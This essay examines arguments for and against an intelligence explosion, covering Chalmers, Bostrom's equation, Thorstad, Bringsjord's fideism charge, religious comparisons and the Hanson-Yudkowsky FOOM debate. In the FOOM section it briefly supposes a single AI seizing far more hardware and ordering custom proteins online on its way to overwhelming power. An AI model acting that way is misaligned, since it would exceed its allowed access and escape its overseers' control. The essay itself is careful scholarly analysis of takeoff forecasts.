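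The table shows gains per generation, but progress per year can stay constant even as those gains grow, if each generation takes longer to build. Suppose each gain is 10% larger than the last, but each generation also takes 10% longer to build, starting at one year. The longer waits cancel the larger gains, so the score rises by a steady ten points a year and takes 90 years to reach ten times the human level. Chalmers expects later generations to come faster because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. That is plausible, but the speedup is another quantity with no value in the argument.

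Speeding up a weak chain also helps only to a limited extent. Even if each generation took half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's example, the score would still stop at 200 with q at 90%. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers replies that speed alone could have much the same effect as superintelligence. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years.

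### Reasons to expect large gains

Chalmers offers little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10% gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As an example, he takes Alan Turing's design ability to have been only a little greater than the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance.

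His stronger point is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the greatest intelligence that physics allows. This is a good reason to think that machines can become much more intelligent than people, but it does not show that each improvement will be as easy to make as the last.

A journal published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's 2010 paper, and he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close, objecting that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each system to exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether a system that much better will always be within reach. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue and that he had no knockdown argument.

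He also reported a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who defined a superteacher as someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better probably cannot train pupils to become teachers who are 10% better still, and human brains limit what any pupil can learn. If AI design is different, it must be because of facts about AI.

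Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon tried to supply such facts in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They listed advantages a digital mind would have over a brain. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 75 metres per second, far slower than signals in a computer. A computer can fill a warehouse because it doesn't have to fit inside a skull. Training a human expert takes decades, but anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program immediately. A program could also inspect and edit itself. Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that human-level AI had a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion.

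Most of these advantages make the first gain larger but don't change the ratio between later gains. The move from nerves to wires, for example, can happen only once. A large first gain still matters a great deal. If the first machine scores 200 instead of 110, and each later gain is 90% of the one before, the ceiling on scores rises from 200 to 1,100.

Copying is different because it can repeat. As in the loop Scott Alexander described, AI researchers' discoveries can make it possible to run more AI researchers. This is much more believable than a chain of lone machines, each designing its successor. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list does not settle whether the extra researchers can keep up as discoveries become harder.

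### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom put the same reasoning into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Bostrom argued that an intelligence explosion was likely because AI would increase optimisation power by adding its own effort to that of its human designers, while recalcitrance stayed low.

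His illustrative model starts when the AI contributes as much effort as all the humans working on it. From then on its own contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence, I. He also assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1 ÷ I, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures correspond to the equation

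dI/dt = 0.0385 × (1 + I) × I

with time in months and I starting at 1. Inside the brackets, the 1 stands for human effort and I for the AI's. The final I comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1 ÷ I. Changing only the recalcitrance, with the same starting speed, gives very different forecasts.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1 ÷ I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
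| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The equation becomes a worked-out model only when someone specifies the recalcitrance. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect it to be low. An AI might improve quickly by reading a huge library or running on more hardware, or its designers might lack only one crucial insight.

Participants in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of that chapter, doubted that these opportunities would remain by the time AI reached human level, since developers would surely have exploited anything so easy and useful before then. They were right about the library, since companies now train language models on much of the public internet from the start. One participant found the chapter's case "too qualitative" to show that AI would behave differently from other technologies, and wanted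 to know how much optimisation power Bostrom expected.

### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the growth assumptions behind the claim that AI will improve at a sustained, accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

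He thinks Turing's example falls well short of that. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support.

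Thorstad then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Physical limits and resource shortages stop most rapid growth. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If only nine tenths of an algorithm's running time can be eliminated, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

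These are good reasons to expect a limit, but not to expect a low one. A tenfold acceleration of AI research would fit ten years of progress into one, which already counts as an intelligence explosion. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis with a similar distinction between a weak version and a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for safety.

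When Riley Harris summarised Thorstad's paper for an online forum, one commenter replied that standard growth models can predict hyperbolic growth even when ideas become steadily harder to find, if AI can replace most human labour and the extra output can pay for more AI workers. Another commenter defended the paper on the grounds that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as a reason for doubt, not a refutation, and that a proponent can always assume stronger growth to overcome them. That defence is fair, but anyone who makes it concedes that the result depends on which effect is larger.

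### Where the measure of intelligence decides the result

Thorstad's most technical criticism concerns Bostrom's evidence that recalcitrance was falling. That evidence comes from Moore's law, the long-running tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Bostrom supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort rose greatly, citing a leading economic estimate that doubling the capacity of chips took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

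This does not follow for the chips themselves. Effort per doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit of capacity, and a doubling in 2014 added far more units than one in 1971. With a doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold, so effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000 (three million divided by 18). Recalcitrance fell almost as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his equation still gives hyperbolic growth if optimisation power rises in proportion to capacity.

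Thorstad's conclusion therefore also depends on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. If each doubling of capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, each equal gain in intelligence took 18 times as much effort by 2014. In that case, recalcitrance did rise, and there is no explosion.

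But a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten. So a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds by the same factor every year. Thorstad also challenged proponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, is now a reasonable candidate, though it doesn't measure the ability to design AI.

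Chalmers anticipated this difficulty and conceded that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore suggested replacing intelligence in the argument with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of it. An explosion in programming ability would matter outside programming only if it also improved other abilities, such as scientific reasoning.

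Programming is a better starting point because researchers can measure it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the first link of Chalmers's chain is no longer hypothetical. Estimating q still requires knowing how much each improvement in programming adds to the next, separately from what extra chips and human researchers add.

### How much the argument can justify

Good and Chalmers give sound reasons to think that an intelligence explosion is possible. People can already improve AI, human intelligence is probably nowhere near the physical limit, and nobody has shown that the gains must shrink quickly. Anyone who says such arguments leave only faith overlooks these reasons. Chalmers draws the suitably modest practical conclusion that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

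Whether an explosion is probable depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose someone gives 95% to AI, 95% to AI+ if there is AI, and 80% to no defeater intervening. If they give the third premise 20%, their credence in AI++ is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.20, or about 14%. If they give it 80%, the result is about 58%, and the argument provides no reason to choose 80% over 20% or the reverse.

A credence of 50% is not a neutral compromise either for someone who does not know whether q is above or below 1, because the value of q depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the right-hand column of the first table rises by equal steps, so q falls from 110% to exactly 100% even though the machines are the same. A credence in the third premise has to come from evidence about a particular ability, which philosophical argument cannot replace.

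The same gap limits Thorstad's conclusion. In a working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published article calls them "undersupported". "Undersupported" is easier to defend. If the assumptions lack support, the argument leaves one's credence in an explosion where it was before, and that credence is low only if one already had grounds for thinking an explosion unlikely. His examples of slowing growth are such grounds, but they do not give a value for q either.

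The argument is even less useful for predicting dates. Someone who accepted every premise and ruled out every defeater would only have to believe that AI++ will arrive within a few centuries. The argument's last step could take decades, which is too slow for an intelligence explosion. Good guessed 1978 in his 1962 essay, and three years later he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky extrapolated hardware trends to put the singularity at 2021, but he later abandoned both the date and the method.

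## The charge that belief in the singularity is faith

Good and Chalmers offered arguments for an intelligence explosion, but some critics think that belief in a coming singularity is a kind of faith. The most careful version of this charge is *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. Fideism is the view that one may or should believe something without evidence, or against it. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello conclude that people who expect the singularity are fideists, and they doubt that anyone should take fideists seriously in science or engineering. They do not claim that the singularity won't happen.

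### Proof, perception or faith

Bringsjord and colleagues discuss events that are weighty, unseen and distant in time. An event is weighty if expecting it would lead rational people to greatly change their beliefs and behaviour. Their main examples are Christian miracles such as the Resurrection. They put the singularity in the same class, whether or not it has anything to do with religion, and define it as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people.

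"Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic" recognises only three views about how to support a belief in the singularity. Rationalists demand a valid deductive argument. Empiricists demand direct perception of the event, perhaps with some deduction from there. Fideists believe despite little or no evidence. The paper grades an argument's premises on a scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. The upper half of that scale appears below.

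| Strength of a premise | Example | View that accepts premises this strong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1 | Strong rationalism |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me | Moderate rationalism |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Guilt in an American murder trial | Weak rationalism |
| Probable | A claim somewhat likelier than not | Weak rationalism |
| Counterbalanced | A claim not worth betting on either way | Fideism |

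The authors hold the strong view. They also grade empiricism and fideism, in less detail. The bravest fideists believe contradictions, as Søren Kierkegaard recommended, while the most timid accept a conclusion even though one of its premises is merely counterbalanced.

The case against believers then proceeds by elimination. Nobody has seen a superintelligent machine, so perception is no help. That leaves deduction, and the authors take the argument that Good proposed and Chalmers rewrote. They concentrate on its opening premise, that people will create human-level AI:

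- It is not certain, because one can consistently suppose that human minds compute things no ordinary computer can.
- It is not beyond reasonable doubt, because nobody has refuted that supposition beyond reasonable doubt.
- It is not evident, because what people could observe in 2012 pointed the other way. A bright toddler was far better at conversation than any machine, and no machine could write programs as well as a beginner.
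- It is not even probable, because people have worked on formal reasoning since Aristotle and still had no such machine, despite hardware much faster than the brain. The authors concede that this "isn't much of an argument". They add that believers never explain how greater-than-human intelligence would differ from the human kind.

The point about certainty does very little to show that belief in the singularity is faith. One can also suppose without contradiction that the sun will not rise tomorrow, and nobody calls it faith to expect the sunrise.

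### Minds beyond ordinary computers

The supposition about human minds matters more in a companion paper by Selmer Bringsjord, *Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle* (2012). The paper relies on the idea of a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any ordinary program given enough time and memory. Mathematicians have also defined more powerful machines, such as ones that finish infinitely many steps and then carry on. According to Chalmers's summary, Bringsjord argues that a Turing machine can never create one of these more powerful machines, so a chain of self-improving AI systems can never reach superintelligence. He also argues that humans already belong to the more powerful kind, so ordinary AI can never match them.

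Chalmers gives four replies. First, intelligence varies enormously among systems of the same computational kind. If human brains are no more powerful than Turing machines, mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to that kind, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that people are near the top of it. Second, the theorem about what machines can create covers only a machine working with its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. An AI that could manipulate physical processes might use them to assemble something more powerful than itself. Third, Chalmers sees little reason to believe that humans exceed Turing machines. Fourth, if they do, some natural process in the brain must make it possible, and engineers might be able to build that process into an AI.

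The first reply defeats the main argument, because an intelligence explosion only requires machines to do what people already do, much better and faster, not to compute anything previously uncomputable. This reply doesn't defeat the argument that humans are beyond the reach of AI, but that argument depends on a claim about the brain for which there is little evidence.

### What the three categories leave out

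Most forecasts rest on induction, which infers what will probably happen from what has happened so far. The book's introduction, by Eden and colleagues, describes one such argument, the "Argument from Acceleration", which extrapolates trends in computing and economics. Induction is neither deduction nor direct perception, so it seems to fit none of the three views.

If a trend has held for decades, a forecaster can add the premise that it will hold until 2040 and deduce the rest of the forecast. But that premise is at best probable, so only weak rationalism could accept the argument.

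The same is true of any forecast of a new event. In the summer of 1939, several physicists believed that an atomic bomb was possible. Such a bomb would have major consequences, nobody had seen one, and the first was six years away. Experiments had shown that a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others, but nobody had shown that engineers could obtain enough of the right material. Strong rationalists, moderate rationalists and empiricists would all have had to call the physicists' belief faith. Strong rationalism even disqualifies the belief that the First World War took place, since people today know of it from testimony and documents, which are not certain.

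So a forecaster can hope to satisfy only weak rationalism, which is a poor standard. Suppose an argument has three premises, each 60% likely given the ones before it. A weak rationalist may believe the conclusion because each premise is probable, but the chance that all three are true is only about 22%.

The standard can also be too strict. Suppose there are four independent ways to build human-level AI, each with an even chance of working. Any argument that relies on one of them has a counterbalanced premise, so it counts as fideism. Yet the chance that at least one works is 94%. A believer can escape the charge without new evidence by changing the premise to "at least one will work". Credences avoid both problems because they measure how strong the support is instead of sorting beliefs into supported and unsupported.

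The authors' discussion of weak rationalism is also brief. They say they have not seen such humility among people who proclaim the arrival of superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of Good, but not of Chalmers, who gave human-level AI by 2100 only somewhat better than even odds. They also treat believers as committed to a date within a century, which is stricter than anything Chalmers argued for.

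Their complaint that nobody specifies what greater intelligence means has held up better. They wanted it defined by which mathematical functions each kind of mind can compute, which is the wrong measure for the reason Chalmers gives. But the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) makes a more practical version of the complaint in *Where I stand on RSI* (recursive self-improvement). He finds that discussions of RSI keep leaving intelligence undefined. AI is much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so he wants forecasts about specific, measurable tasks.

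A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a simpler objection to the word "fideist" when the paper's abstract came up in the thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. A fideist thinks evidence is unnecessary, but most believers on the forum thought that they needed evidence and had it, so at worst they were wrong. This seems right, because offering a bad argument is different from claiming to need no evidence.

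### The toddler test

The remark about the toddler was true in 2012 but is now false. AI systems converse fluently in dozens of languages, explain jokes and summarise long documents, none of which a toddler can do. A child still learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs, but the remark was about communication, not learning. The example about programming no longer holds either, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

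In a 2011 abstract with the same title as the chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord treated such observations as evidence against the singularity. If a machine's failure to talk was evidence against it, success must be evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how surprising the success would have been if no singularity were coming. Suppose someone in 2012 gave human-level AI within a century a 50% chance, and thought fluent machines by 2026 were four times as likely if it was coming as if it was not. The arrival of fluent machines should have raised that person's odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%.

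A higher credence in human-level AI raises the credence in superintelligence by a smaller amount. With the cautious figures used earlier for the rest of Chalmers's argument (95% for somewhat superhuman AI, 80% for nothing getting in the way, and 20% for the step to superintelligence), going from 50% to 80% on human-level AI raises the credence in superintelligence from about 8% to about 12%. Even certainty about human-level AI would raise it to only about 15%. The 20% figure would stay the same, because a machine's ability to talk is little evidence of whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier.

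The toddler's defeat removes the best observation behind the charge, so anyone who repeats the charge today needs a new observation to support it. The defeat doesn't show that everyone who believed in the singularity in 2012 had good reasons, since some may have been lucky.

### Resemblance to religion

Other critics are more interested in where the belief comes from and what it does for people than in whether it has enough support. Their claim is sociological and could be true even if the singularity arrived next year. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies scholar Robert Geraci (2010) says the promises he studies matter "whether or not they are plausible".

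Geraci uses "Apocalyptic AI" for a group of popular science books, above all those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers expected God to defeat evil soon and establish a new kingdom, where the faithful would live forever in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expect technology to overcome the limits of the body soon. They think people will then copy their minds into machines, live forever in a virtual world and even recreate the dead. Kurzweil openly calls his work a spiritual quest, and Geraci does not accuse either writer of hiding any of this.

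Geraci also contrasts these books with attitudes in Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow that objects can be sacred. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them. This is decent evidence that a society's religious background affects which stories about robots people find appealing, but it isn't evidence about how fast AI will improve.

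The parallels are also strongest for ideas that an intelligence explosion does not require. Good's argument does not involve immortality, resurrection or escape from the body. Commentators offered theological works and science fiction stories as forerunners, but Chalmers noticed that very few of them involve machines that design better machines. Religion may well help explain the appeal of Kurzweil's paradise, but it explains much less about that feedback loop.

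In 2026 writers have compared fear of AI, as well as hope for it, to religious faith. Ruby Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes the hopeful version, a dream in which technology repairs the world and frees the mind from the body. Russell Johnson (2026), in *The Grim Satisfaction of AI Doomsaying*, compares people who predict disaster from AI to prophets who promise salvation along with destruction, and sees faith in technology beneath their fear of it. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres goes further and considers those who fear AI and those who want to accelerate it to be members of one faith, divided over how the world will end. Lambert uses "religious" more narrowly, for the step from anxiety about busy AI agents to predictions of human extinction. He doubts fast self-improvement on technical grounds,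 including the rising cost of each advance and the diminishing returns from running more agents at once.

Fear of death could explain why someone believes that AI will make people immortal, but it doesn't so easily explain why someone believes that AI will kill everybody. If both beliefs count as signs of the same faith, the charge has a weakness, because it is hard to name a belief about powerful AI that would not count.

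Resemblance to religion is evidence that a forecast is false only if false forecasts are more likely to resemble religion than true ones. They might be, since people accept a comforting or thrilling story on weaker evidence. But in that case the resemblance is mainly a reason to give less weight to the fact that many people believe the story.

Suppose someone starts with a 20% credence in an intelligence explosion and then learns that most of the well-informed people they know expect one. If such agreement would occur 50% of the time when an explosion is coming and 10% of the time when it is not, their credence should rise to 56%. But if the idea is so attractive that the agreement would occur 80% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false, their credence should rise only to 25%. The idea's appeal does not weaken other evidence. For example, a computer-checked proof by an AI is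 just as valid if everyone involved hoped for immortality.

Motive can also influence choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the threshold behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. It makes sense to check such choices for wishful thinking, though finding it would not show which number is right.

Tracing an idea to religion does little to show that it is false, as a commentary in *Singularity Hypotheses* illustrates. The cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen agrees that the idea of surviving death as software comes from religion, and that fear of death is a plausible reason for its appeal. He also rejects the claim that a future AI could bring back the dead. Yet he thinks some form of technological immortality is possible in principle, if electronic parts gradually replaced those of a living body.

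### Scepticism that faces the evidence

The philosopher Dan Williams shares the sceptics' doubts about imminent superintelligence but thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the people who predict it as charlatans. They include pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

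Williams calls his own position responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI can do what it visibly does, does not confidently predict that progress is about to stop, and does not assume that human abilities depend on some mysterious mechanism that no machine could have. The arguments of Bringsjord and colleagues now fall short of that standard. Their examples of what AI cannot do are out of date, and their doubts about human-level AI depend partly on the possibility that minds can do things that ordinary computers cannot.

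Williams's general reason for doubt preserves the best part of their case, which is that extraordinary events are rare and require extraordinary evidence. If the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution count as the only comparable transformations in about 10,000 years, then as a rough estimate, the chance of one starting in any given decade is 0.2%. Evidence would have to be about 500 times as likely if a transformation is coming as if it is not to make it an even bet. Evidence 100 times as likely would raise the probability to about 17%.

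The 0.2% starting point is probably too low for the 2030s, because it is an average over a thousand decades and machines did no research in almost all of them. But a forecaster who thinks the present decade is special has to explain how special it is, which takes a model or at least some measurements.

Williams is a sceptic, but he also thinks sceptics must accept that the proponents of imminent superintelligence may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. This is a better response than the charge of faith, because it lets sceptics assign a low credence to imminent superintelligence while still requiring them to take the question seriously.

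### Marks of faith-like confidence

The charge of faith is more useful when it is about how someone holds a belief than about which belief they hold. One sign of faith-like confidence is that evidence doesn't change it, or changes it in only one direction. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2030, and thinks there is an even chance that AI's time horizon will double in the next four months. If a doubling would raise their estimate to 70%, the lack of one has to lower it to 50%, because today's estimate must be the average of the two. Someone who would rise to 70% after a doubling but stay at 60% without one should already be at 65%.

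Patel passes this test at least in part, because he brought his forecast forward by years as AI improved. Sceptics can fail it too. Someone who cited machines' inability to converse as a reason for doubt, but remained just as doubtful after machines learned to converse, was never relying on that reason.

Another mark of faith is that the believer doesn't say what result would count against the belief. Lambert quotes a forecast by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that people who expect an explosion within a few years will turn out "directionally correct" but factually wrong. Ngo's forecast can be proved wrong because he adds that there will be no superintelligence within eight years. Without a date or a size, "directionally correct" would fit almost any future in which AI keeps improving.

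Naming a date is not enough, however. In 1970 the Christian author Hal Lindsey predicted that the events of the end times could take place within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares him with Kurzweil because both expected the world to be transformed within a generation and in distinct stages. Lindsey even agreed that the test of a prediction is whether it comes true. But he took his date from scripture and saw current events as fitting the predicted pattern. To avoid reading events this way, a forecaster should also say in advance how much a failed prediction would lower their credence. For example, they could commit to dropping below 10% if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and the speed of progress did not double.

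Faith-like confidence is also stronger than its grounds support. To be 90% confident in a forecast that depends on three steps, one must give each step a probability of about 97% on average. Private evidence may justify the confidence of people who have seen it, but it does much less to justify the confidence of someone who has only heard that it exists.

Good was more certain than his reasons justified when he wrote "unquestionably." Bringsjord and colleagues made the same mistake in the other direction when they called it "highly unlikely" that people would create human-level AI, based on an argument they admitted was weak.

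## Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden takeoff and the debate over its missing model

In November 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a debate, on a blog they shared, about whether a single AI could improve itself from insignificance to overwhelming power within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson spent about a month asking for the model behind Yudkowsky's forecast. Yudkowsky gave many reasons and one small equation, but he did not estimate the most important quantity, how much each improvement in an AI helps it find the next.

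### A fast and local jump

Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump in capability, in which one AI would advance over weeks or hours, rather than years or decades, and leave every other project behind. He called this an AI going "FOOM". He thought such a system could soon make advances that would take people decades, probably including machines built molecule by molecule, and that it might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet.

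Hanson also expected fast change, and objected mainly to the claim that it would be "local". He thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century. Judging by the jumps in growth that came with humans, farming and industry, he expected another that would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. But he put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

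They also disagreed about how much the AI would grow. Hanson guessed that it would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week, which he counted as sixty doublings, or one every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that developers would need some years to bring an AI to a critical point, and that it would then grow between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it had nanotechnology. The next day he added that his core argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years instead of a week. That is a much weaker claim than "weeks or hours", so how well the forecast has done depends partly on which version one judges.

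### What Yudkowsky had written down

Yudkowsky's central reason for expecting a sudden takeoff was that an AI could work on its own design. If it finds a better way to store memories, it can adopt the method and look for the next improvement with a better mind. People have never been able to redesign their brains, which stayed much the same while they invented writing, science and computers. Yudkowsky also thought an AI might suddenly gain far more hardware. The brains of human ancestors grew fivefold in about five million years, but an AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. A few deep insights into intelligence might also make many improvements possible at once.

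Yudkowsky offered these as alternatives, any of which might be enough. But they are not independent, because all of them fail if further gains in ability quickly become much harder to get.

Yudkowsky's evidence on that point came from evolution. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans developed science. So natural selection seems to have produced a very large gain from fairly small changes. Hanson answered that a fourfold difference is far too small to show that returns do not diminish. Yudkowsky also pointed to the brain's visible flaws, such as slow neurons and muddled reasoning. Hanson was not persuaded, because someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

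The equation is about computer chips and resembles Solomonoff's example. With a first doubling time of 18 months, that series of doublings would end after 36 months. Yudkowsky's version lets the engineers benefit from each small improvement at once. If τ is the time they experience and t is calendar time, then

dτ/dt = e^τ, which gives τ = −ln(C − t)

The speed of the chips is 1 ÷ (C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C. With an initial doubling time of 18 months, that happens after about 26 months.

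Hanson thought it was too easy to get this result by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. For example, if each doubling needed twice as much thought as the last, the faster engineers would still take 18 months for each one.

Yudkowsky (2013) gave a good answer to this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If chips had been getting harder to improve at that rate, human engineers, whose brains do not speed up, would have seen progress slow down long ago. Thorstad cites an 18-fold rise in the research needed per doubling, which allows a rough check. Over about 21 doublings, that means each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. Engineers who became twice as fast with every doubling would more than make up for that, and the series would still end after about 42 months. However, this calculation counts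 only the time spent thinking, and chip companies also have to build factories and run experiments.

Yudkowsky based the rest of his forecast on judgement. He wrote that real takeoffs would include so many jumps and bottlenecks that no mathematics could predict their course, and concluded, "So I stick to qualitative predictions." Hanson thought the dispute depended on how many powerful insights into the design of minds remain and how quickly anyone could find them. He calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its ability by a million, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky reported that he had exhausted himself on a walk by asking why he believed that much of the AI problem reduces to large insights, but he never gave Hanson an estimate.

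### Ideas tested on past growth

Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to use concepts that had already been tested successfully on familiar cases. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, and that people can tell which ones work only by trying them on cases they know a lot about. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth against data, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts himself.

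Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Engelbart planned for his team to use its tools to build better tools, and he understood the potential of computers earlier than almost anyone. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need not only a few big insights but also thousands of small ones from a large community. Yudkowsky rejected the comparison because Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the people using them.

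He distrusted past growth in general as a guide for the same kind of reason. A trend is a fair guide while its causes stay the same, and he would not have bet against extending Moore's law from 2008 to 2015. But that trend was produced by engineers thinking at human speed, so it was no guide to what would happen once much faster minds did the work. The Lucas critique in economics is a similar warning that a relationship that held under one policy may break when the policy changes, because people change their behaviour. Von Foerster's population curve failed in this way when people began having fewer children.

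When Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth spurts did not continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half. Hanson had also written a growth model with machine workers, but the machines in it only became cheaper, not faster or more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky doubted that economists had tested this model any better than his own equation.

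He was right about that, but it helps his forecast only a little. If past growth is a poor guide to a world with faster minds, a forecaster should be less sure that growth will follow the old pattern. But a single AI overtaking the whole world is only one of many alternatives to that pattern.

### Returns on an AI's own thinking

By 2013 Yudkowsky was asking for numbers too. He called the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra thinking an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its own hardware and algorithms.

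Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It plays the same role as q in the calculations on Chalmers's argument. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a few neutrons emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting those, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi could predict the critical point because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands AI algorithms nearly so well.

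He describes three possibilities:

- If k is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose that doing w units of work on itself gains an AI only log(w) units of ability. A million units of work then yields about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds roughly 0.00001.
- If k is just above 1, the whole economy speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
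- If k is far above 1 and the AI can reinvest without waiting for new chip factories, it goes FOOM.

The historical evidence Yudkowsky lists is mixed. Chess programs improved slowly with extra computing power, which Thorstad later cited too, but better software helped a great deal. The program Rybka was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power, even before counting Deep Blue's 480 custom chess chips. The annual number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.

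He relies most on human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans each took very roughly two million years. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, one would expect the second step to have taken ten times as long as the first. But equal times imply equal difficulty only if selection for intelligence was equally strong throughout. According to a summary of the work, *New report*, it was probably getting stronger, so the later step may have been harder than its duration suggests.

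Yudkowsky concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that a good model would have to explain them together, but he did not supply such a model. He proposed that each side in the debate write down curves relating investment to results, say which curves history rules out, and state what else it assumes. He left this as an open problem, and other researchers later wrote and calibrated equations for the feedback loop.

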